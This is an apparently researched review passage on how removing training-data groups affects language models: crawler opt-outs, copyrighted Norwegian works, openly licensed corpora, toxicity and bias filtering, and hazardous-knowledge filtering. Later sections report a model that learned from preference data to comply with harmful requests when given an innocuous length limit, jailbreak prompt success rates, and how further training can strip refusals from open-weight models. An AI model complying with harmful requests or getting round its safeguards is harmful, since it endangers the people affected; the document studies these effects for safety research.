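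These groups overlap only partly. Stack Exchange blocks crawlers, but its users' answers carry an open licence, so a developer who obeys robots.txt drops the site, while one who requires open licences can keep its text. A personal blog with no licence and no robots.txt file would be kept under the first policy and dropped under the second.

The exclusions also remove very different amounts of text. When Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered FineWeb-Edu to exclude sites that block crawlers, it lost 8 per cent of its tokens (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*). Ten large news sites that block crawlers, including those of the *New York Times* and the BBC, together supplied only about a billion tokens. Books and newspapers under publishers' control make up a third of the words in the mainly Norwegian corpus described in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la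 Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). An open-licence rule removes nearly everything from a web crawl, since only a small fraction of web text carries such a licence (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*).

### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on a full corpus and one trained on the same corpus without opted-out sites. This is a leave-group-out effect where S is all the opted-out text. Common Crawl, the archive behind FineWeb-Edu, obeys robots.txt on the day it visits a site, so its older crawls contain pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers. Fan and colleagues applied the January 2025 rules to every page, regardless of when it was crawled. The filtered corpus had slightly less news and science and slightly more text from personal blogs, but its mixture of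 topics and formats otherwise hardly changed.

Three models with 1.5 billion parameters were each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The first used the full corpus, and the second left out the opted-out sites. The third left out those sites and 1,158 news publishers, to imitate a withdrawal by the whole news industry, which removed about another 4 per cent of the tokens.

| Training data | Average of ten benchmarks | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
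|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

Excluding the sites appears to raise the reported average score by 0.3 points, but that gain comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of which of two words fits a sentence. Guessing scores 50 per cent on Winogrande, and the model trained on the full corpus barely beat that. Without Winogrande, the full-corpus model leads by 0.3 points.

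The 5.3-point gain on Winogrande is more likely to be noise than an effect of deleting news and medical sites, since each arm has only one model and there is no obvious reason why the deletion would help. Standard deviations between runs can reach 2 points for models of about this size, as an earlier section described. If all ten benchmarks were that noisy, a gap of at least 5.3 points would appear by chance on at least one of them nearly half the time.

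Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. If each benchmark has independent noise of 1 point, the difference between two ten-benchmark averages has a standard error of 0.45. The true effect of the exclusion could plausibly be between a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 1.2. Fan and colleagues' conclusion that the gap is close to zero is reasonable if it means that the gap is probably under a point, but the experiment can't show that there is no gap.

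All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so other web pages replaced about 8 billion tokens of opted-out text. The result therefore shows that typical opted-out pages help about as much as other educational pages on these tests. Developers who already use every suitable page would also lose 8 per cent of their supply of text, and this experiment doesn't measure the effect of that loss.

Fan and colleagues did find gaps on Pinocchio, a test of factual knowledge. The model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply much of the structured text, and that newspapers help models resist falsehoods. However, removing all the news publishers caused no drop on Pinocchio's questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where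 newspapers ought to matter most.

### Copies that survive the filter

Republished articles may explain part of the small effect of news. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of the corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with pages from three opted-out sites.

| Site | Matching documents, full corpus | Matching documents, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
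| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Filtering removed only about a quarter to a third of the matches with the *New York Times*. The rest included an article republished on a personal website and a long quotation on a British entertainment site. Neither site had blocked crawlers, so a filter based on web addresses kept both.

A match doesn't always mean that someone copied the opted-out site. Medical Xpress republishes press releases and news-agency reports, and many matches come from other sites that carried the same material. The Stack Exchange matches include a passage by the computer scientist Donald Knuth and lines from Poe's "The Raven", which users quoted in their answers. The copies that remain after removing Medical Xpress are therefore often of text that someone else wrote, whereas removing the *New York Times* leaves copies of the newspaper's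 own work.

Because of these copies, a developer can comply with opt-outs and lose little model performance, but opting out is less effective for publishers. The experiment with 1,158 publishers measures what their web addresses contributed to a corpus that still contained some of their articles.

### Returning text in the cooldown

Fan and colleagues also measured the gap with less compute. They trained a model only on text that obeyed the opt-outs, then ran the cooldown several times, with and without opted-out text from one field. The fields were news, medicine, and mathematics and science, each represented by a few of the largest blocked sites. One set of cooldowns ended at 100 billion total training tokens and another at 1.7 trillion. The table gives results for the longer runs.

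| Text added to the cooldown | PubMedQA | Pinocchio, health and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical papers. Medical text gave the highest score on both tests, and Fan and colleagues treat this as the only consistent effect in the cooldown experiments. But PubMedQA has only 1,000 expert-labelled questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is at most 16 more correct answers. In the shorter runs, medical text raised the Pinocchio score by 0.6 points and lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4.

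The results for news are similarly mixed. News raised the score on facts that change over time by 1.2 points in the shorter runs and 1.3 in the longer ones, but slightly lowered scores on questions drawn from Reuters articles. In the shorter runs, medical text raised the score on changing facts just as much as news did, so that gain is probably noise. The medical result is more convincing because both medical scores rose after long training, and because removing biomedical papers from the Pile also hurt biomedical question answering.

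The medical sites also supplied more text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. Fan and colleagues added each set in its natural proportion to a corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens, so a cooldown of 100 billion tokens contains only about 200 million tokens of medical text and 20 million of news. An experiment with so little news text could easily miss a benefit from it. It is also surprising that so little medical text would raise a score by 2.4 points, which is another reason to repeat the runs.

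The medical sites included BioMed Central, a publisher of open-access papers. A developer could get many such papers under an open licence from another archive without ignoring anyone's robots.txt file. The medical gap therefore results partly from excluding web addresses, and a developer could reduce it by finding licensed copies.

### Remembering the *New York Times*

To study one rightholder more closely, Fan and colleagues took 12,800 *New York Times* articles from the full corpus. They gave each model the opening of an article and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. They also wrote 1,000 four-choice questions about facts in the articles.

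Excluding the opted-out sites reduced the average length of the longest copied run from 23.1 to 21.3 with openings of 256 tokens, and reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 28.9 to 27.5 per cent. Fan and colleagues conclude that complying with opt-outs reduces copying but also loses knowledge. The fall in copying is more credible than the fall in accuracy, because it also appeared with shorter and longer openings. The fall in accuracy is only 14 questions out of 1,000, on a test where guessing scores 25 per cent.

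More training on other text also made up for the lost knowledge. The model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens without opted-out sites answered 30.2 per cent of the questions correctly, more than the model trained on 100 billion tokens of the full corpus. Adding news back during the cooldown of the longer run made no difference.

Models this small are poor at recalling articles in any case. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, answered 89.8 per cent of the questions without seeing the articles. A model that large can lose more knowledge if a newspaper withdraws, but it may also learn the same facts from other sources. Fan and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gap grows with model size. They also couldn't properly test mathematics and science, because their models were too small to reason well.

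### Norwegian books and newspapers

The Norwegian government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors, so it asked the National Library to measure what their works contribute to language models. With publishers' consent, de la Rosa and colleagues used digitized books and newspapers that rarely appear in web crawls. They built a base corpus of 40 billion words and an extended one of 82 billion, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each.

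The extended model's total score across nine skills was 6.73 per cent higher than the base model's. This comparison comes close to a removal experiment, because both models trained from scratch for 64,000 steps. The base model made about three passes over its corpus and the extended model about two, so repeated text took the place of the missing works in the base model's training. But books and newspapers under publishers' control made up only about 65 per cent of the extra words in the extended corpus. The researchers also added web pages, code and foreign-language text to keep the balance of languages the same. The base corpus also contained copyrighted works, since much of it came from ordinary web crawls.

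To separate the sources' effects, de la Rosa and colleagues trained copies of the finished base model for another 10,000 steps, each copy on a different selection of the publishers' texts.

| Text added | Words (billion) | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | +5.2% |
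| Translated books | 4.7 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

The gain from nonfiction and newspapers together is well below 9.59 per cent, the sum of their separate gains. Redundancy between the two may explain some of the shortfall. But every run had the same number of steps, so the combined run trained less on newspapers than the newspaper-only run did, and this dilution alone could explain the shortfall.

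The base model didn't get 10,000 extra steps, so the gains also include any benefit from longer training. The fiction result makes this less of a concern, since that model trained for just as long and its score fell. A copy of the base model trained further on the base corpus would have been a better control. The newspaper and fiction models also ran on different kinds of hardware. In the researchers' earlier check for hardware effects with smaller models, losses differed by less than 0.05, which is small but not negligible.

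Adding newspapers raised the scores for Norwegian language and translation by 31 points between them, while the scores for the other seven skills fell by about 5 points in total. Those two gains may partly reflect a better grasp of what the tests required. When de la Rosa and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on nearly 5,000 written instructions, its translation score rose by more than it had with newspapers, and its total score passed that of the extended model without fine-tuning. Once both models were fine-tuned, the extended model's lead shrank to 2.9 per cent.

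The extended corpus's lead fell to only 0.6 per cent when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral may already have trained on so much text that more of it made little difference, or its undisclosed training data may have included similar books and newspapers. The first explanation would mean that authors' works add little to a model that has trained on plenty of other text. If the second is right, the comparison understates what those works contribute, because both models had trained on such material.

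### What adding works shows about removing them

In the Norwegian additions, the model trained only on newspapers for its last 10,000 steps, whereas in the extended corpus newspapers were 11 per cent of the words and were mixed with the other text. The figure of 6.37 per cent therefore doesn't estimate what the extended model would lose without newspapers. It might lose much less, because it would still have the nonfiction books, or more, because it would not have trained on newspapers early on.

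The additions support a ranking of the archives for late training, but they don't provide a fair basis for dividing a payment between them. On these tests, a developer with a Norwegian model and time to train on one more archive would do better to license newspapers than novels.

After seeing the study's results, some rightholders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that covered newspapers in the base corpus. De la Rosa and colleagues removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words or 2.5 per cent of the base corpus, and trained new models that they describe as performing on par with the old ones. The small effect is unsurprising because they removed such a small share of the corpus.

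### The evidence on books

The negative result for fiction depends heavily on the tests. De la Rosa and colleagues measured translation, summarization and factual knowledge, among other skills, but not storytelling. Fiction gave the best score of any selection for varied and readable writing, 7.83 per cent above the base model. The researchers call for tests of creative writing and understanding of plot. A novelist could reasonably object to a payment scheme based on scores from the current tests.

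Evidence from English, including the Pile removals described earlier, suggests that books help, though it is hard to interpret. *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares models whose continued training to handle longer texts did or did not include Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books that disappeared from public download sites after complaints of infringement. For one method, YaRN, leaving out Books3 raised perplexity on old public-domain books from 6.02 to 6.59, about 9 per cent.

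Han and colleagues credit the quality of professional writing for the benefit of Books3. But without Books3, perplexity on scientific papers rose even more, from 2.96 to 3.30 (about 11 per cent). A collection of trade books should help most with other books, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed. For a second method, the figures without Books3 come from a new run of published code, which could differ from the original run in other ways. Both comparisons start from Llama 2, so they show only what the books add late in training.

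### Training only on openly licensed text

The Common Pile tests a much stricter exclusion. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that are in the public domain or openly licensed, including research papers, government documents, patents, code, old books and video transcripts. They rejected licences that forbid commercial use or changes to the text. They also left out some sources because of licence laundering, in which someone reposts a work under a licence that its owner never gave. As with the republished newspaper articles, the copy carries permissions that the owner of the original did not grant.

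Kandpal and colleagues first trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Their filtered version of the Common Pile beat three earlier openly licensed corpora on every benchmark. Compared with FineWeb, a web corpus without a licence restriction, it did better on tests of academic knowledge but worse on most others, and clearly worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday reasoning. They point out that training on tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports helps on HellaSwag. People publish a lot of this text but rarely under an open licence.

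The two Comma models that followed each have seven billion parameters. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat models trained with similar amounts of compute, such as Llama 1 and MPT-7B, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was especially strong on code but again trailed on HellaSwag and PIQA. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 and OLMo. These results show that a developer can build a useful model from openly licensed text.

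Comparing Comma with Llama doesn't measure what unlicensed text contributes to Llama, because the models differ in much more than the licences of their training data. Comma had its own tokenizer, quality filters and cooldown on selected sources. Most of the models it was compared with date from 2023, when developers knew less about choosing data. If better filtering raised Comma's score by 3 points and the loss of unlicensed text lowered it by 3, the two models would tie despite that loss. Kandpal and colleagues did run one true removal experiment, in which they left a group of task datasets out of their own corpus and found a notable drop only on HellaSwag.

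Comparing models with equal training budgets also hides a shortage of text. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train Comma on two trillion tokens, and they expect it would have done better with less repetition. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most benchmarks. A developer limited to the Common Pile couldn't train on that many tokens without far more repetition, though licensing isn't the only reason Qwen3 8B did better.

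The shortage is worse in other languages. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest openly licensed collection of German text they knew of, which has only 154.56 billion tokens. News and cultural works supply 82 per cent of it, mostly from historical newspapers and old books, while scientific writing supplies 0.5 per cent. The training data for a German model limited to this collection would therefore include plenty of nineteenth-century journalism but very little modern medical writing.

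### Larger models and mass withdrawal

Obeying robots.txt, by contrast, still leaves enough text for a large model. In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls, as Fan and colleagues had done. They report that on multilingual tests, their models match or beat some models whose training data is undisclosed.

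Apertus shows that compliance is practical at scale, but there is no matching model trained on the unfiltered text, so we can't use it to measure the compliance gap at 70 billion parameters. We can't tell from it how much opt-outs reduce copying either, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues also used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model can't easily learn passages word for word.

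There is therefore good evidence that exclusion barely reduces performance only for small models tested on general benchmarks, with the opt-outs of early 2025. Exclusion plausibly does more harm in specialist fields, and the medical results lean that way, but they need repeated runs. There are two reasons to expect more harm at scale. Larger models can retain more of the rare facts that only one publisher reports, and longer training runs use up the spare text that replaces a lost source. These studies didn't test either effect directly.

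Many sources repeat each other's content, so today's small losses don't show how much models would lose if sources withdrew en masse. Opt-outs have already spread quickly. Fan and colleagues cite losses of 5 to 7 per cent of tokens from three other web corpora in April 2024, and few of the largest sites that opted out had blocked OpenAI's crawler before mid-2023. If blogs and forums follow the newspapers in opting out, their copies of the newspapers' content will also become unavailable.

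An experimenter could test this by removing opted-out sites in stages, for example 8, 20, 40 and 80 per cent of the corpus, and deleting matching passages from the remaining sites each time. Each stage would need several seeds and two versions, one that keeps the number of training tokens fixed and one that reduces it as data is removed. Questions about recent events and specialist medicine would be more informative than an average of general benchmarks. If losses rose slowly at first and then sharply, publishers acting together would have much more bargaining power than the current compliance gap suggests. Developers who expect such withdrawals could also train separate expert modules on publishers' text, so that they can remove them later.

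## Tracing toxicity, bias and hazardous knowledge to data

Developers also exclude text that they expect to make a model insulting, prejudiced or dangerous. Arguments for this often combine three claims: a domain contains harmful text, patterns in the text match the model's behaviour, and removing the text changes that behaviour. Only the third claim describes a leave-group-out effect, and it can be false even when the other two are true.

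The first claim is easy to check, but the answer depends on the classifier and threshold used. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites a finding that 4.3 per cent of GPT-2's training documents score at least 0.5 on the Perspective API, which automatically rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The paper's own filters use thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so they remove far more text than a 0.5 threshold would.

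Toxic text can also be useful. Longpre and colleagues found that books had the most profane, toxic and sexual content of any domain in the Pile, but also ranked among the highest in predicted quality. Removing books from the training data lowered question-answering scores, but those scores don't measure whether books make a model more toxic.

### Gender and occupations

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, tested the second claim. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the training corpus of OLMo 7B. They counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words.

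Thaler and colleagues then had OLMo 7B complete sentences about each occupation, using 23 prompts and four sampling settings. The share of female responses correlated strongly with the share in the corpus, but was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. They conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its data.

They discarded any response with both male and female words, which could account for some of that gap. Suppose 30 per cent of the gendered words are female, and each response contains two gendered words chosen independently. Then 9 per cent of responses are entirely female and 49 per cent entirely male, so only 16 per cent of the responses they keep are female. Real responses usually describe one person, so the distortion is probably much smaller, but it is in the same direction as the reported amplification.

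The female share rose to 10.5 points above the corpus figure after instruction tuning, and to 27.1 points above it after preference training as well. Thaler and colleagues point out that the data for these stages had a better gender balance than Dolma. However, a change in prompts may explain part of the increase, since the original model completed sentences while the later versions answered requests to describe a person.

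The correlation is good evidence that the original model learned its associations from text like Dolma, but it doesn't show which text a developer would have to remove. If news, fiction and forums all associate engineers with men, removing any one of them may change little. In the pronoun experiment described earlier, Nadkarni and colleagues tested the effect of changing the data directly, by editing documents and retraining the model.

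### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre and colleagues tested the third claim by filtering C4 at several toxicity thresholds and training a model on each version. These results come from retraining, unlike the unlearning estimates on ToxiGen described earlier.

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were the worst at recognizing it, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models best at recognizing toxicity were trained on text from an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. A developer building a content moderation tool may therefore want to keep text that a chatbot developer would remove.

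The filters also affected ordinary question answering. The table compares them with filters that remove low-quality text.

| Text removed | Share of corpus kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7 |
| Most toxic | 86% | −1.2 |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0 |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 |
| Lowest quality | 84% | +1.0 |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2 |
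| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1 |

Longpre and colleagues caution that the losses from toxicity filtering may result from having less training data. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because one quality filter raised the score despite removing slightly more text than the toxicity filter that kept 76 per cent. But the quality filter also removed unhelpful text, which could have offset the harm from having less data. Removing the same amount of text at random would show whether having less data explains the losses.

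The results on toxic generation are harder to interpret. Removing either the lowest-quality or the highest-quality text made the models generate more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues infer that a single quality score can't explain the effect. It is also possible, as with the Pile removals, that the one model trained on the full corpus was an unusual baseline.

Toxicity filters can also remove text that isn't harmful. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that two earlier studies found that removing toxic training text marginalized minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. If a classifier misclassifies a dialect as abusive, filtering removes the dialect from the corpus. Testing the model's output with the same classifier would then hide the problem, because the loss of the dialect would lower the measured toxicity.

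### When toxic data makes detoxification easier

These filtering results describe models before developers train them to behave politely. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. They trained OLMo-1B models on a constant amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added enough posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of the mixture. They trained two models with different seeds for each mixture.

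They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores, here from 0 to 100, for responses to ToxiGen prompts and to RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic completions.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
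|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The effect of removing 4chan therefore depends on what happens after pretraining. On ToxiGen, removing it lowers toxicity by 8.1 points if the developer does nothing else, but raises it by 11.4 points if the developer adds preference training. A developer who planned to add preference training but measured only the pretrained model would wrongly conclude that removing 4chan makes the final model less toxic.

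Li and colleagues explain the result in terms of entanglement. Suppose a model represents each feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in its activations, written as a vector vᵢ of length one. The entanglement of feature i is then

max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j.

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the model one unit along the toxicity direction also moves it 0.8 units forward or backward along some other feature's direction. Steering against toxicity may therefore damage an unrelated ability. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and four dimensions, adding training data for a rare feature reduced that feature's entanglement.

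The researchers measured entanglement in OLMo-1B only indirectly, by training simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the model's activations. The classifiers were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average for the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than for the one trained with none, with larger gains in a few parts of the model. This fits the explanation that lower entanglement made detoxification easier, but doesn't establish it.

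The experiment also lacks a control for the type of text. Adding 4chan increases the amount of informal conversation and the length of the training run, as well as toxicity. Adding the same amount of text from a well-moderated forum would show whether toxicity itself mattered. Li and colleagues also chose the 10 per cent mixture because it gave the best results with steering. With 15 or 20 per cent 4chan, toxicity after preference training was still lower than with no 4chan data.

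Stronger steering lowered toxicity further but harmed the model's general ability. With 10 per cent 4chan data, strong steering reduced the ToxiGen score to 2.6, but the loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by about 46 per cent. Weak steering raised the loss by only 0.03, so its results are a better argument for including the toxic data.

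Li and colleagues also tested prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the model trained with 4chan and 46 per cent against the one trained without it. With only 200 prompts, a difference this size could easily be chance. The experiment is a good reason to test filters on finished models, but it isn't the "definitive answer" on toxicity filtering that they claim.

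### Toxic sentences and stereotypes

Toxic text could also teach a model prejudices that appear in polite output. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this by training small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, including speech to children, books and subtitles. Each model took about 30 GPU-hours to train, compared with more than 500 for the standard language model BERT. Even in this child-oriented corpus, classifiers labelled 3.39 per cent of sentences toxic or hateful.

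The researchers measured bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than one that goes against the stereotype. An unbiased model would score 50 per cent.

Removing all the toxic sentences significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed grammar and general knowledge. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences did similar harm to performance but didn't reduce bias as much, so lower performance can't explain the whole reduction. The control was needed because more capable models tend to score higher on these bias tests (the correlation between performance and bias was 0.83 across nine small models), so anything that makes a model worse might also make it look less biased.

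Trhlik and colleagues conclude that removing toxicity itself reduces bias, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences in inoffensive language while keeping their meaning, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced its own biases. Another possibility is that stereotypes survive polite rewording, in which case deleting the sentences reduces bias by removing what they say about a group rather than the insults. A control that removed non-toxic sentences about the same groups would help separate these explanations.

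The same study tested the effect of gender imbalance. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which enlarged the corpus by about 59 per cent. This clearly reduced bias, while duplicating an equal number of random sentences reduced it only slightly. Repeating the gender swap with several seeds gave similar results. Bias can therefore come from an imbalance across the whole corpus, and a developer may be able to correct it by adding text instead of removing a source.

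These experiments are useful for choosing what to test in larger models, but they don't show how a modern chatbot would behave. The tests measure a model's preferences between sentences, which have only a limited correlation with bias in practical tasks.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

A developer who finds a bias in a finished model also needs to know which stage of training to examine. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own public fine-tuning dataset. They fine-tuned both models on both datasets with three seeds each, then measured 32 biases.

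Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar patterns of bias than models fine-tuned on the same data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group are close together and far from other groups. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretrained model and 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data. Grouping by pretrained model also scored higher for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

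A score of 0.104 is still low, so the pretrained model explains only a limited part of the pattern. Itzhak and colleagues call pretraining the main source of the biases, but OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Their main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and may leave more of the original behaviour in place than full fine-tuning would. The results for Llama 2 and Mistral, which were fully fine-tuned, make this less of a concern.

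The results are consistent with Thaler and colleagues' finding that later training greatly increased the share of female responses. Such training can move every occupation's average in the same direction and still leave much of the stereotyped ranking intact. In their study, traditionally male occupations still had fewer female responses than others.

Swapping the fine-tuning data can link a bias to a stage of training, but not to a data source. Feng and others (2023), whom Thaler and colleagues cite, had already followed political biases from pretraining data through language models to downstream tasks. To attribute a bias to a group of newspapers, an experimenter would still have to retrain the model without them and repeat the later stages.

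### Hazardous knowledge

Filters for hazardous knowledge aim to remove specific abilities, such as knowing how to make a weapon, rather than a tone or attitude. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering pretraining data as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and claims that this safeguard resists tampering.

Tampering matters because someone with the parameters can train the model further. If a model knows how to make a weapon but has learned to refuse, a little further training may remove the refusal. If the model never learned the information, the attacker has to teach it. To test this, an experimenter trains models with and without the hazardous text, then gives both the same further training on hazardous material. Write T for that further training. The effect of filtering is

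f(T(A(D without S))) − f(T(A(D))),

where f is the score on a test of hazardous knowledge. The filtered model may start far behind and then catch up quickly, so the amount of further training belongs in the result.

Researchers usually test for hazardous knowledge with proxies, such as multiple-choice questions on related science, because asking people to attempt a real attack would be dangerous. If a model trained on filtered data scores no better than guessing, it can't answer those questions, but the filter may also have removed ordinary biology or chemistry. Testing those subjects separately is more informative than averaging over general benchmarks, because an average could hide a serious loss in one subject.

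The amount of text that a filter removes can also be misleading. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly removing 1 per cent of the rest. It removes 9,500 hazardous documents and about a million harmless ones, and leaves 500 hazardous ones in the corpus. The model's loss of general ability would come almost entirely from the removal of harmless documents. If the remaining 500 hazardous documents repeat the same instructions as the 9,500 removed, the filter might barely reduce the model's hazardous knowledge.

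A filter that only searches for copies of known documents would miss rewritten versions. *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts for rewriting a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam, which can preserve the technical content while changing almost every sentence. Even a perfect filter wouldn't necessarily stop the model from using a document that someone supplies in a prompt. Testing the model with and without such documents would show how much protection remains.

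### A harmful habit from preference data

Filtering is easier to evaluate in later training because the datasets are smaller and developers can compare models before and after each stage. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2 7B developed a harmful behaviour during preference training. The model usually refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It complied in 7.63 per cent of responses to 120 such prompts, compared with almost none before preference training.

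The preference data contained 378,341 pairs of responses from 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the accepted one. In some pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused, so training on these pairs taught the model to comply.

To find such pairs, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the earlier model's average activations as it processed each response. They subtracted the activations for refusals from those for harmful responses, which gave a vector representing the behaviour. They also computed a vector for each training pair by subtracting the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which measures how closely a pair's vector aligns with the behaviour vector.

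They checked the ranking by changing the preference data and repeating the preference training.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 1.66% |
| Remove every pair involving four source models | 1.17% |

Removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, to a rate of 2.86 per cent. After random removals of different sizes, the rate ranged from 6.67 to 8.18 per cent, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain the fall. This is convincing evidence that the highest-ranked pairs contributed to the behaviour. Scores on school mathematics and instruction following hardly changed.

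The 85 per cent reduction from removing four source models is less precise. The researchers chose models whose accepted responses appeared unusually often among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They tried this with four ranking methods, and 85 per cent was the best result. The four models in that run, which included GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, supplied 92,622 accepted responses, about a quarter of the dataset. The researchers also removed pairs in which these models supplied the rejected response, so the total removed was probably larger.

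Only about 1.2 per cent of those accepted responses were among the 3,000 highest-ranked, compared with 0.8 per cent for the dataset as a whole. Removing the source models therefore discarded a lot of data that the ranking hadn't singled out. The study reports no control that removed four random source models or the same number of random pairs. Without one, we can't tell how much of the larger reduction came from removing those particular models and how much from less preference training.

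### One origin or many

Removing the preference data as a whole would remove this behaviour, because the model almost never complied before that stage, but this doesn't show that one source model was responsible. When Xiao and Aranguri ranked pairs by having a language model judge their toxicity, they selected four entirely different source models. Removing those models reduced the harmful rate to 3.03 per cent.

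The two reductions, 6.46 and 4.60 points, add up to more than the original 7.63 per cent. The behaviour might therefore need contributions from both sets of models, like the translation skill that required documents in both Welsh and English. But the removals also overlap, because a pair with one response from each set belongs to both groups. Removing both sets together and comparing the result with random removals of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

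Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage can put a limit on how much of a behaviour that stage explains. Xiao and Aranguri found that OLMo 3 7B gave harmful responses to certain role-playing prompts 39.3 per cent of the time before preference training and 70.0 per cent afterwards. Skipping preference training would remove the 30.7-point rise but leave the original 39.3 per cent. To eliminate the rest, a developer has to examine earlier data or add training that counteracts the behaviour.

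Gender stereotypes are less likely to come from a single source that can be removed, because they appear throughout ordinary text. Rebalancing the whole corpus may therefore be more practical than removing sources.

Hazardous knowledge can also come from a combination of documents. One might describe a laboratory method and another a dangerous use for it, with neither hazardous alone. If a model has to train on both to learn the combination, removing either would prevent this, but a classifier that evaluates each document separately might keep both. A developer could remove the method to be safer, but the model would then be less able to help with legitimate work that depends on it.
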